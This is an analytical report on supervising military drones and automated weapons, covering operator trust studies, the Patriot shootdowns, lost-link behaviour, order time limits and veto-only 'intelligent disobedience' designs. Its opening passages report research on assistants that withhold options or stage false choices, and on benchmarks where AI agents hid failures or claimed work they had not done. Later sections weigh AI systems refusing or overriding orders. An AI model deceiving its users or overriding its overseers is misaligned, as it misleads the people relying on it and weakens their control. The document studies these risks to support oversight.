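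A machine can hide things from its operator as a way of passing on knowledge. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant has information about which versions will work with the user's other software, but no way to tell the user. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the user picks will work. A drone listing the vehicles near the farm track could similarly leave out those it has identified as lorries. An operator who knows about the filter learns something from the shorter list, but one who doesn't will think that the launcher is the only vehicle there. That may not affect the choice of target, but it gives the operator a false idea of how many people are likely to be nearby.

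Another reason is that people make mistakes. In a second example, a user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a user with the summary expects that setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. With the error rate they use, a user with the summary picks the better setting 98 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. A user with the manual picks correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73 per cent when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The user does slightly better with the summary, although the manual contains everything in the summary and more.

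The third reason, and the most disturbing for a weapon, is that an assistant that lacks information about its user's preferences may present a false choice to learn them. In the example, both available computers are the same type, but the assistant makes one look like another type and learns from what the user picks. A drone would be doing the same thing if it showed its operator invented targets to learn the operator's priorities.

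These incentives depend on what the human and the assistant can say to each other. If the assistant can freely send everything it knows, it never needs to filter the list, and if the user can state preferences, the assistant never needs to offer the false choice. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication fully solves these problems in practice, because messages take time and people misunderstand them. A slow link makes both difficulties worse. The reason for giving a short summary also remains even with free communication, because it applies even when both sides have the same information. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing systems that tell users when information is being withheld and let them override that choice. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty. A drone operator therefore needs to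 know both what the software displays and what it leaves out.

All of this is mathematics and simulation, with no human subjects. For more direct evidence of the problem, Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had a partial view or too little time. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 AI agents built on language models simple reading, writing and searching tasks under conditions that hindered them. All 11 systems sometimes concealed failures or claimed to have done things they had not, without anybody prompting them to. *DecepEval* (2026) tests for similar behaviour under pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline could mean replacement. It counts pausing, asking for a review or issuing a correction as honest responses when an agent can't finish a task. Neither benchmark involves drones, and finding false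 reports does not show that training on partial views caused them. But an operator who receives a language model's summary of a drone's images has good reason to ask for the images too.

### What displays do to awareness and trust

Even accurate reports help only if the operator can use them. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15 and asked them to monitor a simulated ground robot travelling with soldiers. The first group saw only coloured icons showing the current status of the robot's battery, communications, perception and mechanical condition. The second also saw the hazards and safe areas that explained changes in status. The third saw all of this plus the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and how certain the hazard information was.

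The additions made little difference to awareness of the robot's condition. The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four questions that all of them could answer. A combined test of the four questions found a significant difference between the groups, but follow-up tests of each question found none.

There is weak evidence that trust changed. On a questionnaire scored from 11 to 77, average trust fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the status group, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group that also saw reasons, and fell from 61.5 to 60.1 in the group that saw everything. The difference between these changes was barely statistically significant and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation. A second trust questionnaire showed no such effect. Boyce and colleagues varied the display but not the robot's reliability, so their results can't show whether the second group's extra trust was deserved.

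In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues did make the machine fail. Thirty pairs of volunteers worked as navigator and photographer for a simulated drone. They exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was an AI, but who was actually an experimenter following a script. After one routine mission, the teams flew four more in which displays went blank, messages stopped getting through or the AI answered wrongly. In one case, the aircraft flew to an enemy location while the AI gave deceptive answers, which is about the worst failure for an operator who depends on the machine's own reports.

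People volunteered more information to the AI pilot during the failures but trusted it less. According to the paper's abstract, trust between the two humans increased during the failures, but according to its results section, the navigator trusted the photographer more in the routine mission. The routine mission always came first, so some of the drop in trust towards the AI could reflect hours of experience or tiredness. The researchers also combined all the failures when they measured trust, so we can't tell whether the AI's deception reduced trust more than a blank screen did. The AI never volunteered any information, which may have made it a poor teammate even when it worked.

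### Too much reliance, or too little?

Operators who supervise several drones have to judge each one separately. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Students could accept each label unchecked or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In half the conditions all four drones were always right, and in the others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and found out after each answer whether they had been right.

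Students who did not know the drones' accuracy trusted the faulty drone about as much as the three perfect ones. Students who knew the exact accuracy of every drone, which no real operator does, distinguished between them much better in their trust ratings. But their decisions improved only slightly, and Shaw concludes that better calibrated trust "didn't translate to better performance outcomes".

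In a second experiment in the same project, thirty participants each received $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 of it if they performed badly. They defended one zone with four drones while an autonomous partner defended another. Those with more to lose stepped into the partner's zone more often, but they did not score significantly higher. This may be because participants gained 50 points when the partner destroyed the more valuable kind of enemy in its own zone, but only 30 when they destroyed it there themselves. They lost 30 if it got through. Even if stepping in always worked, it was worthwhile only when the partner had less than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. Shaw suggests that people may rely too little on automation when a lot is at stake.

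Professional operators are not necessarily better than students at matching their trust to a machine's reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators in the Army's simulator. Each operator spent an hour searching for a target while a software aid reported possible armoured vehicles, which the operator had to confirm or reject. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent for the others. The researchers expected trust to differ between the groups by one standard deviation, but the difference was less than a fifth of that, and neither trust questionnaire detected it.

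An hour may be too short to judge an aid's accuracy. Even if operators learned whether every alert was correct, an aid with 70 per cent accuracy would get at least nine of the first ten right about 15 per cent of the time, and so look like the better aid. Operators in combat often never find out whether an alert was correct. Wilson and colleagues also found that the most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good aid and the bad one. However, that analysis split 22 people into six groups, so the result needs to be tested in another experiment.

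The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. This bias levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory course could therefore make operators more biased. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, and its participants were members of the public taking a survey, not operators under the pressure of a strike.

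These results seem to conflict. Shaw's participants intervened too much when money was at stake, while some of Horowitz and Kahn's deferred too much. Shaw's students could not tell a good drone from a bad one without help, and the Army questionnaires showed no evidence that the operators could either. The studies differ in who took part, the consequences of a mistake and whether people learned from their mistakes, so they can't yield a single figure for how much operators overtrust machines. None of them used a delayed link or gave operators outdated information, so they may well underestimate how hard remote supervision is.

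### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its operators sit near the launchers, but in a windowless shelter where they see approaching objects as symbols on a screen. They depend on the system's radar and software almost as much as a drone operator depends on a video link.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases, the system had identified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

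The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first case found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The symbol on the screen showed the crew the software's classification, but not how easily a jet could meet the criteria. The crew had about a minute to decide, and believed the missile was heading towards them.

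The battery's crew checked whether the object was friendly. The system sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and no answer came. But neither a missile nor a jet with a broken transponder would answer, and the inquiry thought that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. Data from other radars might have shown where the object had come from, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another unit.

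Friendly aircraft were also far more common than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones. Operators could not have learned about this risk from a symbol on a screen, or from tests in which most of the objects were missiles. The Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

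John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, argued that automation had turned crews from controllers into monitors, a role that people perform badly. He also criticised training that drilled crews in routines without giving them the expertise to recognise when the system was wrong. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis he wrote with Hoffman and Bradshaw, which concluded that complex technology increases the need for expert operators. Armies often buy automation hoping to reduce that need.

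Patriot crews needed a way to tell a false missile warning from a real one in under a minute. Blaming them for overtrust is too simple, because a crew that distrusted every warning would have risked being killed by a real missile.

### What would help operators catch mistakes?

The most popular proposal is for the machine to explain itself. Critics object that explanations can make people trust a machine more without helping them judge it better. Consistent with this objection, the group of students who saw the robot's reasons trusted it more but understood its condition no better.

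Defenders can reply that the reasons did teach the students something. When asked why the robot's resources had dropped, students who saw the hazards were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for those who saw only status icons. Boyce and colleagues left that question out of their main comparison because the status display did not contain the answer. More trust is also appropriate if the machine is reliable. And information can make trust more selective, as when telling Shaw's students about accuracy helped them trust the faulty drone less than the others.

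The reply works only for explanations that contain something the operator can check. "Launcher, because of its shape" adds little to "launcher", but an outline drawn on the image lets the operator see that the shape is a tarpaulin over boxes. Designers should then measure how many wrong identifications operators catch, because even overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that a drone makes 100 identifications, of which 80 are right:

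| Display | Right identifications accepted | Wrong identifications accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Label with explanation | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |

With the explanation, operators make slightly more correct decisions but accept 60 per cent more of the drone's mistakes. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not when each mistake could mean firing a missile at a lorry.

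Evidence that **stated confidence** helps operators is mixed. Shaw's students received better information about accuracy than any confidence figure could give, and it improved their trust ratings more than their decisions. The students who saw uncertainty on the robot's display did no better than the others. A confidence figure is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so designers should at least check that it drops in smoke and other bad conditions, and let the software report "cannot tell".

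**Time-stamped observations**, with labels such as "last checked for people at 14:00", would show the operator which part of the picture is old, and they use almost no bandwidth. None of these experiments tested them, so the case for them rests on reasoning and past strikes. Of the four American strikes, they could have helped only at Minab, where the view was old.

**Raw sensor samples** let the operator compare the software's conclusions with the images behind them. If the drone selects the images, it may send the clearest ones or those that support its label, making the software look more accurate than it is. The ground station could instead request frames at random times. These spot checks can show that a drone is currently working badly, but they will probably miss rare failures. If the software misses visible people in one frame in ten, an operator who carefully checks 20 random frames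 has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. If it misses them in one frame in a hundred, the chance is only 18 per cent.

**Independent sensors** are the only remedy here that doesn't rely on the drone's own data. They have to fail for different reasons. If two cameras each miss a person 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss them 4 per cent of the time. If smoke causes every miss, both will still miss them 20 per cent of the time. A second aircraft approaching from upwind or a soldier with a radio might avoid this shared failure. At the Patriot battery, other units' radar could have provided an independent check, but the equipment to receive the data had not arrived.

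**Training with planted errors** addresses Hawley's complaint most directly. If the software makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 identifications and an operator handles 200 a year, the operator will encounter one every five years on average. If instructors plant a mistake in one of every 20 simulated identifications, the operator will encounter ten in a session of 200. The instructors can also record how many the operator catches, which no trust questionnaire measures.

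Training with planted errors needs care, because an operator who has just seen a drone miscount people may start to doubt its navigation too. Shaw's uninformed students, for example, rated good and bad drones alike. Instructors should explain afterwards exactly what failed and what didn't. Errors should be planted only in simulators, because on a live mission the operator might dismiss a real contradiction as part of the exercise. Setting goals and clarifying roles beforehand can also improve results. In another of Shaw's experiments, with 60 participants, those who did this with their partner scored higher than those who had only played a game together, whether they believed the partner was a human or a machine. In an earlier experiment, calling the machine a teammate had raised trust but not scores.

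Training exercises can include only the errors instructors think of. According to the British inquiry, Patriot crews had trained to recognise generic threats rather than spot false alarms. A crew that had practised with a friendly jet that looked like a missile and did not answer the identification signal would at least have known this could happen.

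## What should the machine do when contact is lost or its sensors contradict the order?

When the link to a drone fails, nobody can correct its order until the link comes back, however well the operator was trained to handle software mistakes. Engineers call this a lost link. What the drone does next depends on a choice its designer made long before the flight.

### Five things a drone can do without a link

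A drone that loses contact can fly home, or circle and wait for the link to return. It can abort, which for a munition that cannot land means crashing in an empty area. It can also continue to the target the operator selected, or search for new ones. These options differ in how closely the drone follows its last order and in what an enemy could gain by jamming the link.

| Behaviour | What it assumes about the last order | What an enemy with a jammer can do |
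|---|---|---|
| Return | The order ends when the link does | Send drones home cheaply, or follow them to their base |
| Loiter | The order is on hold and the link will soon be back | Keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel or a gunner hits it |
| Abort | The order has ended, and a lost drone is better than a wrong strike | Destroy a drone with a radio signal |
| Continue to the selected target | The order still stands and the target has not changed | Block a recall |
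| Search for new targets | The order covers a type of target, not one particular vehicle | Draw the drone to decoys, or shift its navigation so that it searches the wrong place |

Returning home does the least harm on any single flight. But if every drone that loses its link returns, a jammer beside the launcher protects it as well as an air-defence battery would, and the enemy will jam more often. Continuing the attack removes that incentive, but it gives the enemy a reason to jam when the operator needs to cancel the order. If friendly troops capture the launcher at 14:40, for example, the retreating crew has good reason to jam the link so that the operator can't stop the drone from attacking those troops. Searching for a target also risks an attack on something no human has looked at, and US policy restricts it for semi-autonomous weapons.

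The American research agency DARPA spent several years developing drones that keep working when contact is lost. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes the programme, CODE, as software that lets existing aircraft cope with limited bandwidth and broken communications. Hoffman (2018), in *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*, writes that the aircraft would find, identify and engage targets under set rules of engagement while one human supervised them all. According to UPI, a mission commander directed the drones in tests at Yuma, Arizona, in 2018 until the testers degraded or cut communications. After that, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent", according to a DARPA release reprinted by Design World (2018). DARPA (2019) reports that at the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones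 achieved their objectives without communications or GPS.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the CODE aircraft also responded to new targets, so they combined continuing the plan with searching. These are DARPA's accounts of its own programme, and even if accurate, they show only that drones can carry out a plan without the person who made it, not that they should. A plan stored on board cannot include anything the commander learned or decided after the link failed, such as news of a ceasefire.

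### Finishing an attack under jamming

Ukraine uses a much narrower kind of autonomy on a far larger scale. Many of its drones have a "target lock". UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays a description that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave to Business Insider. He said that the operator marks a target on the video and the drone's software then follows it, continuing to the target even if jamming cuts the video or the commands. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* lists the Hornet and LITAVR drones among those with this function, along with the TFL-1, a module that armies can fit to other drones.

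A drone's own maneuvers can break the link, as jamming can. The Hornet drone communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellite. A drone programmed to return whenever it loses contact might therefore abort its attack when it starts to dive. Designers need one rule for losing contact in the last few seconds of the flight and another for losing it earlier.

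The best-known figures for this technology come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the American think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for drones that depend on constant manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* specifies that the AI covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government. CSIS cautions that precision is "not very high", because the forces expect a hit within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point. The success rates also do not show whether the operator had marked the right vehicle or who was standing beside it.

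More recent numbers are larger but less informative about autonomy. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. The count covers all drones, most of which may have no target lock. The rise could also reflect more drones, since the value of the government's drone contracts doubled compared with the first half of 2025.

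Some Ukrainian drones can reportedly find targets as well as finish an attack. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in lorries and says it hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine says that drones which lost their signal followed a planned route and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. Parked bombers are among the easiest targets for such a system because they have a distinctive shape and stand where few civilians go, while supply lorries are harder. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can send Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets they find there (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

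That is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's statement that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human substantially in the loop, unless the operators of these Hornets approve each target over Starlink. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that fully autonomous drones have already killed soldiers, but the manufacturer who supplied the technology told New Scientist that this was a test and that his side had never adopted it more widely. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target using a map a human had drawn. Such a map limits where the drone can do harm, as long as nobody has moved into the area since it was drawn.

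Russia has apparently used drones that have no link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си* adds that the wreckage held a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody could have called the drone back. The Insider says operators directed it towards a specific petrol station, while 24 Chasa says they programmed it to reach a certain area. Both say that software then picked the target and had probably learned to recognise propane tanks. The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) fits 24 Chasa's account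 better than The Insider's.

This account relies entirely on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. If they are right, the drone failed to steer around a building and never reached the tanks, and the software did not mistake the three people for something else. If the drone had flown better, it would have reached the petrol station its operators had sent it to, where people might have been standing.

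### How long should an order last?

A commander can limit how long the machine continues by setting a time after which its permission to strike lapses unless a human renews it. In this report, that limit is called authority expiry.

The farm-track payoffs are enough to work out a limit. Suppose that the link is down, and the drone has a clear view of the launcher with nobody near it. A strike is worth +10 if the commander still wants it and −15 if the commander has called it off. If *p* is the probability that the order still stands, striking is worth

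10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.6. If the commander has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling in each five minutes, *p* falls to 0.9 after five minutes, 0.81 after ten, and so on, in the same way as the chance that a launcher is still where the photograph showed it. After *t* minutes it is 0.9^(*t*/5), which reaches 0.6 when

*t* = 5 × ln 0.6 / ln 0.9 ≈ 24 minutes.

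A graver mistake shortens the time. In the last column, striking after a cancellation is worth −40, perhaps because it would restart the war:

| Minutes since the last contact | Chance that the order stands | Average value of striking, mistake worth −15 | Average value of striking, mistake worth −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 81% | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 73% | 3.2 | −3.6 |
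| 20 | 66% | 1.4 | −7.2 |
| 25 | 59% | −0.2 | −10.5 |

If a good strike gains *G* and a mistaken one loses *L*, the machine should strike only if the probability that the order is still valid is at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, this threshold is 0.8, and permission to strike should lapse after just under 11 minutes. If the loss is 990, the threshold rises to 0.99 and permission should lapse after about half a minute.

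Even 24 minutes is too long if the drone has enough fuel to circle until the link returns, because the calculation compares striking only with never striking. Suppose the link will return in five minutes and the launcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving before then. Waiting is then worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9*p*, or 8.1*p*, because the operator will stop the strike if the commander has cancelled it. Striking at once is better only if 25*p* − 15 is more than 8.1*p*, which requires *p* to be above 0.89. The drone's permission to strike without asking should therefore lapse after less than six minutes. The case for waiting is stronger when the outage is expected to be short.

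The 24-minute limit depends heavily on somebody's estimate that the order has a 10 per cent chance of being cancelled in each five minutes. If the chance is 1 per cent, the limit becomes more than four hours. If peace talks raise it to 30 per cent, the limit drops to about seven minutes. A limit that suited the morning could therefore be badly wrong by the afternoon, and a drone relying on it because contact is lost cannot receive a new one.

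While the link works, a cancellation would get through, so the order's time limit only needs to start running when contact stops. But many radios exchange automatic signals to confirm that they are connected, and these show only that the radio works. They do not renew the order if the commander has stopped paying attention or has not yet heard about a ceasefire. Requiring a deliberate confirmation every few minutes would solve this in theory, but an operator who has to press a button 40 times in a shift may soon press it without thinking.

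An enemy who learns that a drone's permission lapses after 24 minutes needs to jam it for only that long to stop it. This is still harder than stopping a drone that turns back as soon as it loses contact, which takes only a moment of jamming.

A Ukrainian drone that loses contact 1,000 metres from its target, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, arrives in 36 seconds. If an order has a 10 per cent chance of being cancelled in any five minutes, the chance of cancellation in that time is 1.3 per cent, so continuing is easy to defend. If the same drone lost contact at launch and flew 160 kilometres to a search area, it would arrive after 96 minutes, when the chance that the order still stood would be 13 per cent. That chance may be far higher for a standing order to attack military lorries on a supply route, which is much less likely to change than an order to hit one launcher. But long flights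 have other dangers. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error during 200 kilometres of unsupervised flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

### When the camera contradicts the order

A working link does not remove the problem at the farm track, where the order mentions a launcher and the camera shows a dozen people with boxes. Guide-dog trainers have dealt with something like this for a long time. If a blind handler tells the dog to cross a road and a car is coming, a trained dog stays where it is. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers should give AI teammates the same ability, and describes five steps, which Mirsky first set out with Peter Stone. At the farm track they would look roughly like this:

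1. The software starts from standing goals that apply on every mission, such as keeping villagers safe.
2. It interprets the current order, which is to destroy the vehicle beside the track.
3. It infers the plan behind the order. The operator apparently expects a launcher with nobody around it.
4. It checks the plan against the goals and finds a conflict, because there are people within range of the blast.
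5. It mediates, by looking from another angle, asking the operator or suggesting a delay. Overriding the order is the last resort.

The third step is the difficult one for a drone with a remote operator. If the drone detects twelve people, that contradicts an order for a lone launcher, but not an order that reads "launcher, crew of about twelve". Software can guess which of these the operator had in mind, or the operator can add a few words to the order to specify this.

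Mirsky sorts disobedience into six levels according to how much autonomy the machine already has. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2. One that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control. A warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire is at level 4. On this scale, a drone that holds fire is at level 2, while one that leaves its permitted area to chase the launcher, because its software calculated that the operator would approve, would be at level 4. Both count as intelligent disobedience, so anyone who proposes it for weapons has to specify the level.

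Mirsky argues that researchers should start with cooperative settings such as guide robots, where human and machine share goals, before moving to areas such as law enforcement. Designers should, in Mirsky's view, set clear limits and keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models intelligent disobedience as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds, much as an operator gives an order and a drone acts on it.

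The guide dog is an imperfect model for a weapon because its refusals protect the person who gave the command, who will usually be grateful. A drone that refuses to fire protects strangers, and if it is wrong to refuse, the soldiers who asked for the strike may be harmed.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a "MinAI" weapon that attacks only what humans order it to attack, and aborts if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site such as a hospital, or a signal of surrender. They contrast this simpler design with "MaxAI", such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Arkin's software reasons about everything that the laws of war permit, including whether harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. Galliott and Scholz think that having so much to interpret creates more opportunities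 for fatal errors, and that a short list of fixed prohibitions could work with existing technology.

Such a weapon might have spared the hospital in Kunduz if somebody had loaded the list of protected sites. It would not protect the people at the farm track, who display no symbol. The drone could not safely conclude that they are civilians, since they may be the launcher's crew. But it could hold fire without deciding who they are, whenever the scene differs from the operator's description in some way that matters. It could then report that there are twelve people the operator did not mention.

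### Why a veto is safer than a power to attack

MinAI and the farm-track rule can both veto an attack but cannot start one. The same software does far less damage when it can only veto attacks than when it can start them, because humans have already chosen the targets it checks. Suppose it mistakes 1 lorry in 100 for a launcher and 1 launcher in 100 for a lorry. If it may attack any launcher it finds, and 10,000 lorries and 10 launchers pass beneath it, it will attack about 100 lorries and 10 launchers. If it may only check 1,000 launchers that operators have correctly identified, it will wrongly withhold about 10 strikes. An operator can usually order a withheld strike again. An enemy who takes control of the veto can stop attacks but cannot redirect them.

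Software that detects civilians makes two kinds of error, and their effects are easier to judge in whole numbers. Take 1,000 ordered strikes, with civilians present at 100 of them, and a detector that notices the civilians 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the other sites (illustrative figures, and probably generous ones):

| | Civilians present | No civilians | Total |
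|---|---|---|---|
| Drone refuses | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Drone strikes | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The drone refuses 135 strikes, 90 of them rightly. In 10 cases it fails to detect civilians and strikes, whereas an obedient drone would have struck in all 100 cases where civilians were present. An operator should therefore treat a refusal as twice as likely to be right as wrong. That ratio depends on how often civilians are present. When they are rare, most refusals are mistaken, as in the earlier example with 16 correct stops and 98 wrong ones, and operators would soon see refusals as a nuisance.

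The veto can also make operators careless if they expect the drone to catch their mistakes. If they check less and order strikes on 200 sites where civilians are present instead of 100, the drone will fail to detect the civilians at 20 of them. That is twice as many as before, but a fifth of the number an obedient drone would have struck when operators were careful. With this detector, carelessness would have to increase the number of bad orders tenfold to cancel out the benefit. In smoke, where detection might fall to 50 per cent, twice as many bad orders would be enough.

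### Fake crosses and troops under fire

Critics of the MinAI proposal expect that if a red cross stops a missile, enemies will paint red crosses on their launchers. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war, but concede that many fighters break those laws anyway. Their better answer is that the weapon responds only to *unexpected* protective symbols. Once people have checked a marked site with the Red Cross and found the marking false, they can set the weapon to treat the symbol as expected and ignore it. The paint therefore causes a delay. If the check takes ten minutes, a launcher with a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each five-minute period has a 19 per cent chance of escaping. The delay is a real drawback, and an enemy could cause it again by painting new crosses.

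In a subtler trick, researchers added marks resembling wear to a stop sign, and an image classifier took it for a speed-limit sign every time. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that found no such errors when software had to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. They conclude that fooling a detector from every angle and distance would be difficult, though they call for more research. Both results concern road signs and date from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about today's software or aerial views. If someone does hide a real red cross from the software, the weapon does what it would have done without a veto.

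They also argue, less convincingly, that if the other side damages the weapon's sensors in self-defence, it is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the veto is no longer needed. But the people who damage the sensors may not be the people at the target. Soldiers who dazzle every drone over a town will also dazzle the one above its hospital. If a drone can no longer check for civilians, that should be a reason to hold fire, at least until someone else has checked.

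The more serious objection is that a mistaken refusal can get friendly soldiers killed. With the earlier payoffs, each correct refusal avoids a loss of 20 and each mistaken one gives up a gain of 10. Over 1,000 strikes, 90 correct and 45 mistaken refusals therefore produce a net gain of 90 × 20 − 45 × 10 = 1,350. The veto does more harm than good if the average loss from a mistaken refusal exceeds 90 × 20 / 45 = 40. The loss is unlikely to be that large when the target is a parked launcher, but it could easily be when a platoon is about to be overrun.

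Letting the operator overrule the drone reduces the harm from false alarms but also allows errors the veto was meant to prevent. The crew that watched the Uruzgan convoy had already explained away a report of children, and might have done the same with a refusal from the drone. Before an override, a commander could require the operator to look at the image that caused the refusal and to get the agreement of a second person who has not followed the mission. When troops are under fire, the commander could reduce the veto to a warning. If the link is down, nobody can overrule the drone, so a contradiction between its sensors and the order should be enough to stop the strike, even if the order has not expired.

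### Two aircraft that overruled their pilots

Aviation has more experience than any army with machines that override a human at the controls. Mirsky thinks such overrides suit navigation because it has clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable real-time data. One system for a fighter and another for an airliner show how much these overrides depend on the data.

The US Air Force introduced the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain and continually calculates the path of an emergency climb. If that path is about to touch the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control. Its designers ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions. In 2016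 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the F-16 out of a supersonic dive. Its developer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept bringing it back up until the aircraft hit the sea. Less than five months later, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

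Both systems overruled pilots on the strength of what their sensors measured, so the difference lies elsewhere:

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | Drone with a one-way veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | Position, motion and a terrain map, with checks on its own data | One sensor | Often one camera |
| How long it acts | A few seconds | Again and again while the false reading lasts | Until someone reviews the refusal |
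| Result of acting by mistake | An unwanted climb | A dive | A delayed or missed strike |
| How the human can stop it | A switch on the control stick | Switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor | A message over the link |

Pilots knew about Auto GCAS and had trained with it. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while trying to counteract it. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

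The direction of the error may matter most. An aircraft that climbs needlessly is usually safe, whereas one that dives near the ground has little time to recover. Wrongly withholding a strike is normally more like climbing, and wrongly starting one is more like diving. The drone meets the other conditions less well. A single camera in smoke is no better than a single faulty sensor, so a veto that nobody has tested in smoke could also fail, and less noticeably than MCAS did. A pilot can override the system at once with a switch on the stick, but a remote operator has to send the override over a link that the enemy may be jamming while troops wait for the strike.

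## How can a commander delegate when the picture may be wrong?

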